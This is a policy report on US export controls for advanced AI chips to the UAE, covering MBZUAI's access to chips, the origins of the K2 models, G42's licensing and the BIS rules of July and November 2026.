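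Xing's best question to Yu was how access to chips at MBZUAI differs from the access that foreign students have at American universities. The legal difference is small when it comes to using a computer. US law treats the release of controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States, but running a program on a controlled chip is generally not such a release.

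The practical differences are larger. US courts and inspectors have authority over American universities, but in Abu Dhabi the US government depends on licence conditions, Emirati cooperation and the university's own controls. The two countries also screen applicants differently. In May 2020 President Trump's Proclamation 10043 barred many Chinese graduate students from entering on student visas if they had ties to institutions supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. A Seven Sons graduate barred by the proclamation could still apply to MBZUAI. The comparison therefore depends on the university's controls over access to its facilities, which Xing called "rigorous" but did not describe.

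Several kinds of record would be evidence of a breach. Shipping documents could show that A100s arrived after October 2023 without a licence, or that some have since left the campus. If BIS licensed them, usage logs could show work for people the licence excluded. Emails or file transfers could show that someone passed controlled technical information to a listed university.

Evidence of a violation could also come from the joint laboratories with Chinese companies. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, suppliers have needed a licence since November 2023 to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to a branch in a third country. If one of those partners had received such chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, that would be a violation regardless of what the laboratory published. No one has made public any records of these kinds. The university, its suppliers or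 BIS would hold most of them, so their absence from the public debate is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

### The Institute of Foundation Models and the origin of the K2 models

MBZUAI kept its American partners and added a presence in the United States. By 2024 it already had a research centre with IBM and belonged to the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI research. In May 2025 it opened the Institute of Foundation Models, which has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to the technology site tbreak. Two months later Xing told Goldman that if the US wanted influence in AI it needed "institutions like this", because other countries would otherwise define the field's direction. A California laboratory puts part of the university's work directly under US law, but it also gives Abu Dhabi the closer connection to American expertise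 that worried the critics.

The institute's main products are the K2 language models. MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025, and their announcement (AAP, *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*) called it "fully open source", from the training data to the software. But according to *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the team built it on Qwen2.5-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose this model because nobody had yet tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would come from their own methods. They then trained it on worked solutions and on problems with checkable answers, and ran the finished system on chips from the American company Cerebras. This transfer of technology from China to Abu Dhabi needed no secrecy, because Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for anyone to use. The claim of full openness fits the institute's additions better than it fits the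 Qwen model underneath, which the paper calls "open-weight".

The institute built its next model without Qwen's weights. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, "built from scratch" on about 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Some of that text was questions and answers that the team had generated with a model from the French company Mistral. In January 2026 the institute used K2-V2 as the base for a new K2 Think. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls it the institute's "first fully sovereign reasoning model", which implies that the Qwen-based version was not fully sovereign.

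Training K2-V2 took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The 400 A100s in Yu's count would have needed more than three years to do that at 40% of their peak speed, so MBZUAI must have had access to a much larger cluster by 2025. For export controls, where that cluster is and who owns it matter more than the chips on campus.

K2 Horizon, a family of six models that MBZUAI (2026) launched on 3 September, continued the change. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes training "from initialization", meaning the institute did not start from another developer's weights. However, three of the models have the same number of layers, width and attention layout as models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, and the two largest follow a design by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Using a published design is common and differs from building on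 a finished model.

Xing's general defence was openness, and the university largely delivered it with K2 Horizon. At launch, the page for the largest model, Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the data, training code and intermediate versions as coming later. By November *K2-Horizon* listed all of them as public, including 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. This makes it hard to argue that the institute is hiding its methods for China's benefit. However, a laboratory at one of the Seven Sons can download all of this material too. An official concerned about illegal transfer would have little reason to object, but one who wants to keep advanced know-how from China by any route may consider open publication worse than a few joint papers.

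No US agency had publicly announced a finding, a penalty or an Entity List entry against MBZUAI by early December 2026. BIS may have examined the university, as Gallagher asked, without announcing it. When BIS eased restrictions on chip exports to the UAE in July 2026, it did not approve MBZUAI by name. G42 and Core42 were the only Emirati commercial entities on the approved list, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) specifies that the approval of UAE government agencies does not extend to their grantees.

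## From case-by-case licences to approved recipients, January 2025 to December 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, American companies needed a BIS licence to export advanced chips to the UAE, and officials could attach conditions to it. By July 2026 G42 could receive the same chips without a licence because it was on a BIS list of approved recipients, which does not include MBZUAI.

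### The Diffusion Rule and the first large approval

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*, top-tier countries could have bought unlimited chips, middle-tier countries, including the UAE, a capped number, and "countries of concern" none. The rule would also have controlled exports of some model weights, which no US regulation covered when Microsoft made its deal with G42.

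BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Lawfare had suggested that the UAE could use its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States as leverage to achieve this. But the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) that chip companies and other US partners had also protested. Emirati pressure was therefore at most one of several causes.

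The older licence requirement of October 2023 still applied to the UAE. That same week Trump visited the Gulf, and the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Press reports said it covered up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth, or 100,000, for G42. The Senate Democrats describe a five-year plan, while a news story reposted by MEXC says it runs from 2025 to 2027. The chips would go to a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

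Deliveries were much slower. In October 2025 the administration had left G42 out of a deal to export Nvidia chips to a few companies in the UAE, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips. This was about a third of the 100,000 chips once discussed for a single year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that they would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, one fiftieth of the planned campus.

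Commerce reportedly gave its approval only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The detailed terms are not public, as is usual for export licences. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size.

### What the UAE offered in return

G42 calls its controls on American chips the Regulated Technology Environment. A company spokesperson told Semafor that G42 had "gold-standard" measures against diversion to China and could safely own the chips as well as house them. An inspector could test that claim with an inventory of the hardware and a list of the customers using it. Commerce could demand reports under the November licence, but outsiders have only G42's description of its controls.

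The UAE also joined the Pax Silica declaration, part of a State Department effort to secure the supply chain for AI. Such a declaration is a political commitment and does not provide a way to trace chips. In February 2026 G42 announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" under the same programme, for the secure export and use of American semiconductors. The Senate Democrats objected that this let G42 define the standards for its own purchases. Their objection is fair unless someone independent of the company checks that the standards are met.

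The UAE's third commitment is to match its AI projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. BIS said in its press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed this promise. Auditors can verify the investment more easily than either of the other commitments, but it does not affect who uses the chips in Abu Dhabi.

After the November approval, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress that the department had done "very thorough due diligence" on G42. When a Democratic congresswoman asked about the company's former ties to China, Helberg replied that "to the best of his knowledge" G42 had severed them.

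### The allegation about Chinese missiles

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that technology from G42 had reached China's military through Huawei and that China had used it to upgrade missiles. The report went further than the warnings of 2023 or Gallagher's letter, because it described a transfer that had already happened. The newspaper cited unnamed people describing classified intelligence from the Biden years. G42 denied the account, and the US government has not publicly confirmed it.

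The accounts also differ on where the technology came from. The newspaper's headline referred to "UAE technology", but the Senate Democrats, citing the same article, wrote that G42 had reportedly provided "U.S. technology". Only the senators' version would point to a breach of American export controls. If the technology was G42's own, the story would still damage the company's claim to be a safe partner, but it would not show that G42 had passed on anything from an American supplier.

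Four days after the article appeared, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a brief urging the government to prioritise security in its AI exports (FDD, 2025). The Commerce Department approved the 35,000 chips three weeks later. The approval does not refute the article, because officials may have believed it but considered the problem solved or the new conditions sufficient.

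### How the rule of July 2026 works

The new rule took effect on 10 July 2026, without a prior public comment period. BIS first changed the UAE's country groups, which determine which exports can go without a licence. It removed the UAE from two groups associated with missile technology and with chemical and biological weapons, and added it to a group made up largely of close US allies.

BIS does not enforce the licence requirement for advanced chips for most countries in that group, but it does for the UAE. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports". An exporter still needs a licence unless the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The same list governs a separate exemption, Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items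 and other sensitive goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No end date |
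| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Covers semiconductors and servers |
| Any other organisation | Licence | No | May ask BIS for approval |

BIS set no limit on the number of chips. Organisations can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Approval does not override the controls in part 744 of the export regulations, which cover dangerous uses and prohibited users, so an organisation on the list still needs a licence to pass chips to a company on the Entity List.

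If Nvidia ships servers to a data centre that Microsoft owns and runs in Abu Dhabi, Nvidia needs no licence, because Microsoft is both the consignee and the end user. The conditions reported for Microsoft's 2024 licence, such as the exclusion of Chinese personnel, do not apply to the new shipment. If Microsoft later transferred the servers to an Emirati firm that is not on the list, that transfer would need a licence.

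The same shipment to G42 is exempt from licensing only until April 2027. Under the Federal Register notice, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The notice does not define that phrase or mention taking back chips that have already arrived. If the status expired, G42 would need a licence for new deliveries but would keep the chips it had, which gives it a reason to order early. The status of G42's other businesses is less certain. BIS extended approval to every subsidiary of the American companies, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry.

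MBZUAI's status has to be inferred. If the university counted as a government agency, it could receive chips without a licence. But it has its own founding law and board and is publicly funded, so it looks more like a grantee or other separate state body than an agency such as a ministry. On a cautious reading, the July rule requires a supplier to have a licence to ship advanced chips to the campus. BIS could settle the question by issuing an advisory opinion or adding the university to the list. In the version of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026, the table for Emirati companies still listed only G42 and Core42.

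A licence requirement for the campus might not keep MBZUAI from getting large amounts of computing power, because Microsoft or G42 could install chips in their own data centres and rent time on them to the university. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, although an exporter who knew the chips were for MBZUAI would have to ask whether the university was an end user.

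### Remote access after July

The main security criticism of the rule also rests on that long-standing position. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials who wanted to stop Chinese customers from using chips in the UAE remotely therefore had to write the ban into each licence. When BIS stopped requiring licences for G42 and the American companies, it gave up the chance to attach that ban to new shipments.

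Just Security made this argument in August, adding that Washington would have less visibility and less legal authority to protect model weights from theft. In July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip controls under Biden, had called the UAE "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Both critics objected that the July rule did not specifically ban this, though neither had evidence that it was happening at G42.

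The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre starts providing that much computing power to such a company after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS put the new control in part 744, so it applies to G42 and Microsoft even though they are on the approved list.

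The protection is narrower than a good licence condition. It applies only from 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 of the newer H100s. The 400 A100s that MBZUAI advertised are a sixth of the threshold, so the university could lend all of them to a Chinese laboratory without triggering this control. The reported terms of Microsoft's 2024 licence were stricter because they prohibited any training of models for people from embargoed countries. The November rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to display.

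In the same rule, BIS imposed new licence requirements for advanced chips on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The UAE was not among them. The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

### The dispute over the administration's reasons

BIS justified the July rule mostly by the US military relationship with the UAE. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during the US campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities. These are reasons to trust the UAE government, and they support the exemption for its armed forces better than the one for G42, whose conduct US agencies had questioned.

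Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, who had answered the first press reports about G42 in 2023, replied for the company. According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, he called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would improve security. At an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, he also stressed the need for a "verified" system of trusted controls. Critics also want verified controls, but they complain that the US government had fewer means of verifying them after July.

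Democrats in Congress suspected another motive. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The Senate Democrats' report, which relies largely on the Wall Street Journal for this, says that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

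The report lists ten government decisions that benefited the UAE after the first payment, including the approval of the 35,000 chips. It raises "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, and the evidence supports no more than that. A president whose family receives money from the chairman of G42 has a serious conflict of interest when his administration rules on G42's chips. However, the order of events does not prove that the payment caused any of the decisions, and some had other plausible causes. The end of the Diffusion Rule, for example, benefited many countries that had bought no stake in the business.

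The report predates the July rule, whose promise of favourable treatment for MGX adds a further example to those in the report. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

### G42's ownership and the latest bills in Congress

According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mostly American owners. On 15 July 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to Americans. Such a sale could fall short of the promise, because Microsoft and Silver Lake already own shares in G42, and selling them a few more would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control.

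A majority sale would make it easier for the US government to oversee the company, as Just Security acknowledges. How much easier depends on undisclosed terms, such as who appoints the board and whether the headquarters moves. The sale would not move the chips, and inspectors would still need Emirati cooperation to reach them. If the sale fails, G42 can still apply to BIS to stay on the list.

Congress has meanwhile concentrated on sales to China itself. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the final version (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Unnamed people cited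 by the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026) said Scott's agreement was the last one needed, because the leaders of both chambers had already accepted the Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and a third bill, MATCH.

The Chip Security Act could matter most for the UAE. As introduced in 2025, it would have required exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help inspectors detect chips diverted from Abu Dhabi, but not remote use by a Chinese customer.
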